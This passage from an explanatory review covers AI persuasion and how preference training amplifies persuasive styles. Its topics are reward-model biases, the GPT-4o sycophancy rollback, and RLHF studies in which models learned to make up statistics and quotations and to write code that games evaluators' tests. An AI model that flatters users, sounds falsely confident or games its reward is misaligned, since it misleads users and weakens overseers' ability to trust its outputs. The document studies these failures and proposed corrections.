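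|---|---|---|
| Information strategy | +2.3 compared with the basic instruction, across models | −16 for the newer GPT-4o and −10 to −14 for GPT-4.5, compared with other strategies |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Persuasion reward model, on Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, on Llama | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Model size was an exception. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate, so a developer can improve both at once.

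False claims might persuade people because they can be more striking than true ones, or they might simply appear when a model has to find more to say. The researchers tested this by instructing the larger Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which is within chance. The test was weak because the instruction produced so few extra falsehoods. However, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion in the rest of the data either, once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. False claims therefore seem more likely to be a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion.

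The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the conversations likely to be most persuasive, based on the language model, strategy, training and use of personal data. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

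All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In the 2026 contest with expert humans, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### Confident wording

The main evidence that confidence makes model text persuasive comes from a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Schoenegger and colleagues paid 888 people to answer ten two-choice questions correctly. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who had instructions to steer them towards the right or wrong answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding.

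When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. The gap was widest for wrong answers, where Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for a wrong one.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. Its text was at a US eighth-grade reading level, and theirs was between third and fourth grade. Claude also used more maximizers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that mark the extreme end of a scale.

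To estimate how much of Claude's lead came from maximizers, the researchers multiplied how much more often Claude used them than humans did by how much more often quiz takers complied when a persuader used them. In an analysis that also included word count and three other features of the text, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Claude wrote so much more than the humans did that it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of everything else about Claude. Length may therefore have mattered more than confident wording in this quiz.

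Other results count against confidence as a general explanation. In a follow-up quiz, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude had, but it did not significantly outperform the human persuaders overall. In the contest with expert humans, adjusting for emphatic words and for hedges such as "maybe" did not reduce the AI's lead.

The difference between the tasks may explain some of this disagreement. A quiz question has a right answer, and someone who says "it's definitely Canberra" gives some evidence of knowing it. Certainty is much weaker evidence on a question like whether to raise a tax, because people on both sides can be equally certain.

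The effect of confidence may also wear off. Claude began the quiz about 13 points more persuasive than the humans and lost about one point with each question, while the humans stayed level. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that some quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. These people complied with Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. Among people who had the same experience with a human persuader, compliance barely changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

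### Emotional appeals

The effect of emotion on persuasion is difficult to study because emotion is difficult to vary on its own. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) compares texts that models wrote when asked to persuade emotionally, when asked to persuade rationally, and when given neither instruction. The emotional request produced the most emotional wording but also the most signs of reasoning. If such a text persuades people, an experimenter cannot tell whether the emotional wording or the apparent reasoning was responsible.

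A cleaner method is to change the emotional force of an argument while keeping its meaning. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) tested this on English and German arguments from political debates, online portals and other sources. In more than half of the cases, the change didn't affect how convincing people found the argument. When it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt. These are ratings, however, and the effect on people's opinions could be larger or smaller.

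Emotion may work best alongside other appeals. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) sorted replies that challenged someone's view by whether they used argument, credibility, emotion or a combination. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded people 41.67% of the time, compared with 57.08% for replies that used all three. The researchers did not assign the appeals at random, so the replies with all three may have been longer or better written. When language models judged the replies in place of people, emotion alone succeeded only about 24% of the time. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for human readers could therefore underestimate emotion's effect.

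People can also misjudge how much emotional material persuades them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examines 73 people who said they had changed their opinion after talking with a model. They rated the model's personal stories as its most persuasive tactic, but their stance changed most often, 83% of the time, when the model encouraged them to consider real organisations or sources. The rate for logical appeals was 50%. The sample is small and leaves out everyone whose opinion stayed the same, so it cannot show how often each tactic fails.

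The speed test offers some evidence on whether a chatbot also persuades by being pleasant to talk to, whatever it says. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to short, slow messages, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. Participants found the restricted AI more human-like, although it persuaded them less.

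Much of the persuasive effect comes from text alone, without any rapport. In the *Levers* experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points further. Listening and responding to the person can explain at most those extra 3.6 points, some of which may come from the additional claims a conversation has room for. Consistent with this, flattery was not associated with changes of mind in the study of spoken conversation. In the quiz, people complied more when a persuader's language was more positive, but Claude's language was no more positive than the humans', so this cannot explain its lead.

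### Attitudes and actions

Facts work less well when the goal is to get people to act. In their second petition experiment, with 9,950 people, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight strategies for getting people to sign. One was to give facts about the issue, as in the *Levers* experiments. Another was emotional activation, which uses vivid imagery and appeals to empathy and outrage. Others included asking people to plan when and how they would sign, to make a series of growing commitments, or to imagine regretting that they had done nothing.

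| Strategy | Increase in signatures (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all strategies | 23.7 |
| Concrete plan | 21.2 |
| Growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The remaining four strategies, including emotional activation, ranged from 16.2 to 20.6 points. Facts about the issue were therefore the least effective way to get signatures but among the most effective for changing attitudes to the petition. Across the eight strategies, how much people said they had learned was strongly correlated with attitude change (0.85) but not with signing (−0.16).

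The difference probably depends on whom each approach reaches, since the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. A supporter of tree protection may need someone to ask her to sign now, but she does not need another statistic about woodland.

Even so, the strategies for action differed less in effect than those for attitudes. The best strategy for action beat an already large increase of 16.2 points by only 7.5 points, while the effects on attitudes to the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The kind of fact may matter too. Claude's successful appeal for Save the Children relied on facts about what a donation achieves, though that experiment did not compare them with an emotional appeal.

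Actions that take more effort may be harder to influence. In the first petition experiment, participants could raise money for the organisation by clicking a button up to 100 times. A conversation with AI added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

### Why many claims might persuade

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, helps sort out the possible reasons. According to the model, people who are willing and able to weigh the arguments in a message, a process called "elaboration", take a central route to a new opinion. People who lack the interest, knowledge or time take a peripheral route and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert or how many arguments there are. Opinions formed by the central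 route tend to last longer.

Readers might weigh each claim separately, as a careful juror weighs pieces of evidence. This would be persuasion by the central route. If so, claims that seem strong should persuade people more than claims that seem weak, and a claim that repeats an earlier one should add little.

Alternatively, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular person. This also belongs to the central route, since the person has to recognise the argument as good. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being that argument. Ten claims will then persuade 40% of people, 20 claims 64% and 40 claims 87%. Each doubling adds 23 or 24 percentage points, which resembles the logarithmic pattern in the contest with expert humans.

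But personal information barely helped models find the right argument sooner, as it should have if finding that argument were so important. Perhaps, as *Levers* suggests, people do not differ much in which arguments persuade them. Models may also be poor at guessing what will persuade someone, even when given that person's reasons.

People might also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. This would be the peripheral route, and weak claims should then persuade nearly as well as strong ones. In the contest with expert humans, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. That seems to fit, but careful people could produce the same result, because a false claim can look as strong as a true one when they cannot check it during a conversation.

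The model also predicts that cues will matter most to people who know little about an issue. AI's lead over human persuaders was indeed larger among people who knew less (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This result does not settle the question either, because people who know less also have more to learn from the facts.

How long the effects lasted is more informative. In the follow-up survey, 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders'. If the AI's fast, long messages had kept people from thinking of objections, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. Both figures are imprecise, but they don't suggest that the AI persuaded people more superficially.

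A direct test would vary the number of claims and their apparent strength separately, but none of these experiments did this. If people found ten weak claims as persuasive as ten strong ones, and more persuasive than five strong ones, they would be responding to the number of claims.

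## How does training on human ratings select for persuasive style?

If people slightly prefer a certain tone, length or layout, training a chatbot on their preferences can give it a strong tendency to write that way.

Shapira and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this process for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Their main theorem holds for any trait that can be scored between fixed limits, so it also covers numbered lists, friendly openings and an assertive tone. They did not study assertiveness, but it is a simple example.

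### From choices to scores

Suppose raters compare two versions of the same medical answer. One reads "this is an ordinary cold" and the other "this is probably a cold". The formula that links such choices to a reward model's scores is known as the Bradley-Terry model. For two answers y and y′ to a question x, it is:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Here r is the score, or reward. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%.

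Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. If raters prefer the assertive version 62% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score it 0.5 higher. The raters may have no opinion about assertiveness and just find that version clearer or more reassuring.

Across many pairs of answers, the average gap in score equals the average of the raters' log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that they prefer the assertive answer. Log-odds become very large in magnitude when nearly all raters agree, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters choose the assertive answer 62% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 0.5% of the time in the tenth, where it contains a dangerous error. They still prefer the assertive answer in 56% of comparisons overall, but its average score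 is slightly lower than the hedged answer's. Raters who reliably catch serious errors can therefore offset a widespread preference for assertiveness in the average score.

### From scores to a new style

Reinforcement learning then weighs these rewards against the penalty for drifting from the starting point. The algorithm maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π_base gives the probability of each answer before this stage and π gives it afterwards. Shapira and colleagues call the starting point the base model, though in practice it is usually an assistant that has already learned to imitate good answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. A larger β makes the penalty weaker and the pressure towards high rewards stronger. (Some papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which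 is the inverse.)

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the average weight, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The theorem follows from this solution. Let g be the trait of interest, for example 1 if an answer is assertive and 0 if it is not. Then

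average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is always positive, so a trait becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the exponential weight, taken over the base model's answers, is positive. This happens when answers with the trait tend to have larger weights.

Training can reinforce a persuasive style that raters don't reward directly, if the style correlates with something they do reward. For example, if a base model sounds assertive mainly when it is right, then rewarding accuracy alone will make it more assertive.

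### A worked example

Assume that 30% of the base model's answers are assertive and that assertive answers score 0.5, while hedged ones score 0. At β = 2, a hedged answer has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and an assertive one has a weight of exp(2 × 0.5) = 2.72. The share of assertive answers after training is

(0.3 × 2.72) / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.54

The covariance formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.36 and the average weight is 1.52, so the share rises by 0.36 / 1.52 = 0.24.

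| | Share of assertive answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 30% |
| After training at β = 2 | 54% |
| After training at β = 4 | 76% |
| Best-of-4 without training | 76% |

The best-of-4 figure is based on the assumption that an assertive answer always scores higher than a hedged one. The system then returns a hedged answer only if all four drafts are hedged. Each draft has a 70% chance of being hedged, so this happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time.

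For comparison, if the raters themselves picked the better of two random drafts, they would choose an assertive one only 35% of the time. Both drafts are assertive in 9% of pairs. In another 42%, only one is assertive, and raters prefer it 62% of the time. Optimising against the reward model starts from the same mild preference but selects for assertive drafts much more strongly.

Answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and other qualities. If these differences are unrelated to tone, they multiply the average weights of assertive and hedged answers by the same factor, so the 54% and 76% for training do not change. But in best-of-4, if these differences make scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, an assertive answer often loses to a hedged one that is better in other ways, so the share of assertive answers rises only to about 41%.

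Training can amplify a trait only if the base model already shows it, and a rare trait can stay rare. If only 1% of the base model's answers were assertive, training at β = 4 would raise the share to just 7%. More pressure also does not always produce more of a trait, because the exponential weight favours rare answers with very high scores. Suppose 5% of the hedged answers are excellent and score 3, which still leaves hedged answers with a lower average score than assertive ones (0.15 against 0.5). Training at β = 0.5 raises the assertive share slightly, to 32%, but at β = 2 the share falls to 5% because the excellent hedged answers receive most of the weight.

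The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and the link from raters to rewards assumes unlimited data. Real training only approximates these conditions, so Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As the theorem predicts, best-of-N selection produced more agreement on these questions as N grew, and less on the rest. Across all the questions, a model agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

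### What reward models prefer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models favor five features in answers: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrote each exaggerated answer to remove that feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

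The reward models scored the exaggerated version higher in more than 60% of pairs, and their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4%. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between the amount of a feature and preference was slightly negative for people (−0.12) but clearly positive for a reward model (+0.36).

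When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied the jargon in answers while keeping the rest much the same, people liked jargon less, but the reward models still rewarded it. Small imbalances in the training data may explain the difference. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Perhaps they were responding to expertise, which often comes with technical language.

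Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that all five reward models they tested favored assertive replies, including the top model in a public ranking. They took questions with known answers and put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before some of the replies. Every reward model scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Earlier researchers had reported that reward models give lower scores to replies that express uncertainty, so the bias has persisted in newer models.

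The same reward models also favoured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model preferred the right answer when the user expressed no view. If the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward model preferred that answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

The preference for long answers has changed more. In 2024, researchers found that longer answers tended to win in preference data, and developers have since curated their data to remove the effect. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one that was either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). An older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded, so they penalised length.

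These rater preferences overlap only partly with what changes people's minds. Favoring long answers should make a model more persuasive, but favoring vague ones should make it less persuasive, because vague answers contain fewer checkable claims. Training a model on approval is therefore a less direct way to make it persuasive than training it on opinion change.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 in size for some styles. Training on such scores could spread one model's phrasing habits to others.

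All of these reward models are public ones. Many companies do not release theirs, and outsiders cannot test them in the same way.

### How firmly raters hold their preferences

Surface features may have more influence when raters have no firm preference about the substance. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the response they had just turned down. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

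The experiment suggests that raters often choose without strong reasons. It doesn't measure how many real preference labels are wrong, because companies do not swap answers on their raters. Wu's participants also agreed with the existing labels in a widely used dataset only 56.1% of the time, though reasonable people may well prefer different answers.

Wu then trained reward models on data in which a program had randomly reversed some of the labels. With accurate labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16. Reversing half of the labels removed all information about preference, but the reward model still ranked answers partly by length, and the correlation rose to 0.39. Reward models are usually tested by how often they agree with people about which of two answers is better. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered that agreement by only 0.9 percentage points, so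 smaller amounts of noise were hard to detect this way.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It had to withdraw the update later that month because the model had become too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

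OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, the company concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

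Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favour answers that agree with the user, partly because agreement seems supportive and partly because the raters share the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should apply most strongly when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up, but this remains a conjecture.

OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release of a sycophantic model. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to launch because of the positive response from users. It later described this as the wrong call. A user trial was unlikely to expose the sycophancy, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem.

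By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

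The episode fits the theorem, since adding a reward that covaries with agreement should make agreement more common. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish results for a version without that signal.

### When style is a merit

Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer a style. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis should say so. The theorem applies to good traits as well as bad ones, and developers rely on it when they train a model to be clear.

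Reward models' preference for lists is mostly one that people share. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when the other answer had no list. In their experiment, reward models matched human judgment more closely on structure than on any other feature, disagreeing with the majority in only about 15% of pairs.

Training can exaggerate even a preference that most people share. A 65.5% preference for answers with lists corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64. If 30% of a base model's answers contained lists, training at β = 4 would raise the share to about 85%, although people preferred the answer without a list in more than a third of comparisons. Whether that is a problem depends on why people disagreed. If lists suit some questions and not others, a good reward model can learn to reward them only where they help. If readers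 have different tastes, a single score will mostly serve the majority.

A reward model should prefer confidence when an answer is right and hedging when it is wrong. Fein and colleagues propose that it rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. Confidence is also useful evidence of correctness if a model is more often right when it sounds sure. The reward models failed this standard because they preferred a direct answer even when it was wrong, which rewards a model for sounding sure all the time.

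Longer answers can also be better ones. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, trained two language models on preferences from two reward models, with and without a simple penalty for long answers. In all four combinations, the penalty lowered the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, in one case from 47% to 40%, but raised its length-adjusted win rate. An automatic judge decided the winners and may have favoured long answers, so the drop in the unadjusted win rate could reflect the judge's bias, the loss of useful content, or both.

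### Proposed corrections

The most direct correction is to subtract something from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive an agreement penalty, which lowers an answer's score by an amount λ if it endorses a user's false belief. They choose λ so that the trained model endorses such beliefs no more often than the base model did:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average exponential weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ is that of the correcting ones. For the assertive answers in the worked example, the formula gives λ = 0.5 at any β, which exactly cancels the gap in reward and keeps the assertive share at 30%. Of the models that satisfy the condition, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should preserve as much as possible of what training was meant to teach.

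Shapira and colleagues proved this result but did not test the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar idea in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to score each answer's sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. To test the corrected reward, they had a chatbot give feedback on 300 poems and measured how much more often the feedback was warmer after the user said "I really like the poem" than after a neutral request. Best-of-N selection increased this difference as N rose to 32 when it used the ordinary reward, but reduced it when it used the corrected one.

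The result supports the idea, but only for one kind of sycophancy and in open models that are now old. Papadatos and Freedman did not study whether other qualities got worse, leaving that for later work.

That drawback may be serious when questions have right answers. Fein and colleagues used probes to remove unwanted preferences from their five reward models. They could not reduce the preference for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestions without also losing some of the preference for agreeing with right ones, or causing some other harm. A reward model's internal signal for agreement seems to overlap with useful signals. The earlier test used poems, which have no correct verdict, so it would not have exposed this problem.

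Their method worked better on hedging and length. After the correction, the reward models penalised uncertainty less but still scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly. The correction for length reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward within each question from 0.10 to 0.04 and raised best-of-N accuracy on mathematics problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. The reward models' overall accuracy on a standard test changed by less than one percentage point.

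Developers can also change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers in which neither had a given bias, such as jargon or vagueness, used GPT-4o to add the bias to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. But disagreement rose by 4.7 points on structure and 3.8 on sycophancy. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so training against these features moved them further from human judgment.

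Shinoda and colleagues tried to correct several biases in a reward model at once without retraining it. They identified the neurons whose activity was most closely related to length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the question, and fixed each one at its typical value. This changed under 2% of the neurons. Language models trained on the corrected preferences had win rates 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher in three of four combinations and slightly lower in the fourth. Unlike the simple length penalty, the method left answers about as long as before.

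### When one bias replaces another

A correction can achieve its goal and still make a model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in an answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, one of which was zero.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
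|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. It also made the model more confident and much less accurate on factual questions that it had to answer in its own words. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have considered the penalty a success.

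Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features such as length, hedging and flattery are correlated, so a model that can no longer earn reward through one may earn it through another. Here, a model trained to be brief can save words by dropping hedges, and reward models tend to score the result as more confident. Brevity may also have directly caused some of the lost accuracy by leaving the model less room to work out an answer.

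In the runs without a penalty, stated confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the level of the original model. Reinforcement learning against a reward model therefore doesn't always make a model more confident, even when the reward model prefers direct answers, as Fein and colleagues found this one did. This is consistent with the theorem, because whether confidence rises depends on how confidence and total reward covary in the answers that a particular model writes.

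Penalties for length could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, sycophancy did not measurably increase in their training runs.

Such side effects are hard to catch because researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but a language model trained with it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap between testing and use when they re-examined a published correction for length. Across all answers pooled, the correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same question, and after the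 correction, all four of the newest reward models penalised length within single questions. For three of them, the new bias was larger than the original one.

They also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can solve this problem, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four cases with different starting language models but the same reward model, correction and test answers, so every possible test score is identical in all four. Yet after training, the correction succeeds without side effects in one case, succeeds with side effects in another, moves the bias elsewhere in a third and overcorrects in the fourth.

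Developers can check whether a correction removed a bias or only moved it to another feature by using the corrected reward to train a model or select its answers, then measuring the quality of those answers and any other biases that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting models. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough of this evidence to show that the bias had been removed and not moved. Even a complete set of measurements would cover only the features that someone had thought to include.

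## Does training make models more convincing without making them more correct?

If raters cannot tell a well-argued wrong answer from a right one, they will give both the same score. The covariance theorem then predicts that training will spread whatever made the wrong answer look sound. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model's reward goes up but its performance on the intended task does not.

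### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing to human evaluators without making them more correct, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a Python program to solve a problem.

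Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and learned to imitate good answers before going through reinforcement learning. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on people's verdicts about arguments for QuALITY answers, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check a program with two or three easy tests.

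People then judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

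| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed how often the answers were correct, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by as much as 24.1 percentage points in reading and by 18.3 in programming. When the model had been trained with the task-specific reward, readers judged its answers less accurately than chance.

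Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are correct both before and after training, and that evaluators accept 70% of the correct answers each time. If they accept 45% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after, overall approval rises from 57.5% to 67.5%. A developer who tracked only approval would see a ten-point improvement even though the model was no more accurate.

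Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry because no one told the models to mislead people or designed a reward for doing so. Earlier researchers had mostly studied models they had instructed or trained to deceive.

On a reading question about journals that anyone can read for free, the model chose the same wrong answer before and after reinforcement learning, that publishers would end up with more money. The earlier version gave a loose argument about subscriptions. The later one made up statistics and presented them in what looked like quotations from the passage, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Evaluators also noticed that the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Reinforcement learning made the model's arguments more consistent, even when the answer they defended was still wrong.

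In one programming example, the later model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The later programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. They put at least as much effort into checking the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

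The reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Was the reading test fair?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports a serious problem in the reading experiment's code. During training, it cut off each passage after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the usual length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage. The model therefore usually could not find the answer, and the reward models could not check it, which left the model little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same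 answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy and reward both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. When they took the full passage away again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain depended on the passage. Even in that run, the reward did not rise at the expense of accuracy, which suggests the original result was fragile.

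In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that developers with limited computing power often have to shorten texts. They say they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its set-up as standard practice.

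The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, but better evidence about tasks where the reward cannot depend on the facts because no one checks them. The finding about people also partly holds, since the evaluators did have the passage and still accepted more of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so no one knows whether the 28% of answers that their repaired model got wrong had also become more convincing.

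The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code truncated roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why missing information can matter so much. If a reward function scores two kinds of answer almost equally, a tiny change in the scores can abruptly switch the best policy from one to the other. When truth doesn't affect the reward, a slightly higher score for statistics or neat quotations may decide what the model learns.

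### A judge that can see everything

Reward hacking can also happen when the judge has all the information it needs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. A good enough mathematician could have checked everything on the page, but as training went on, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

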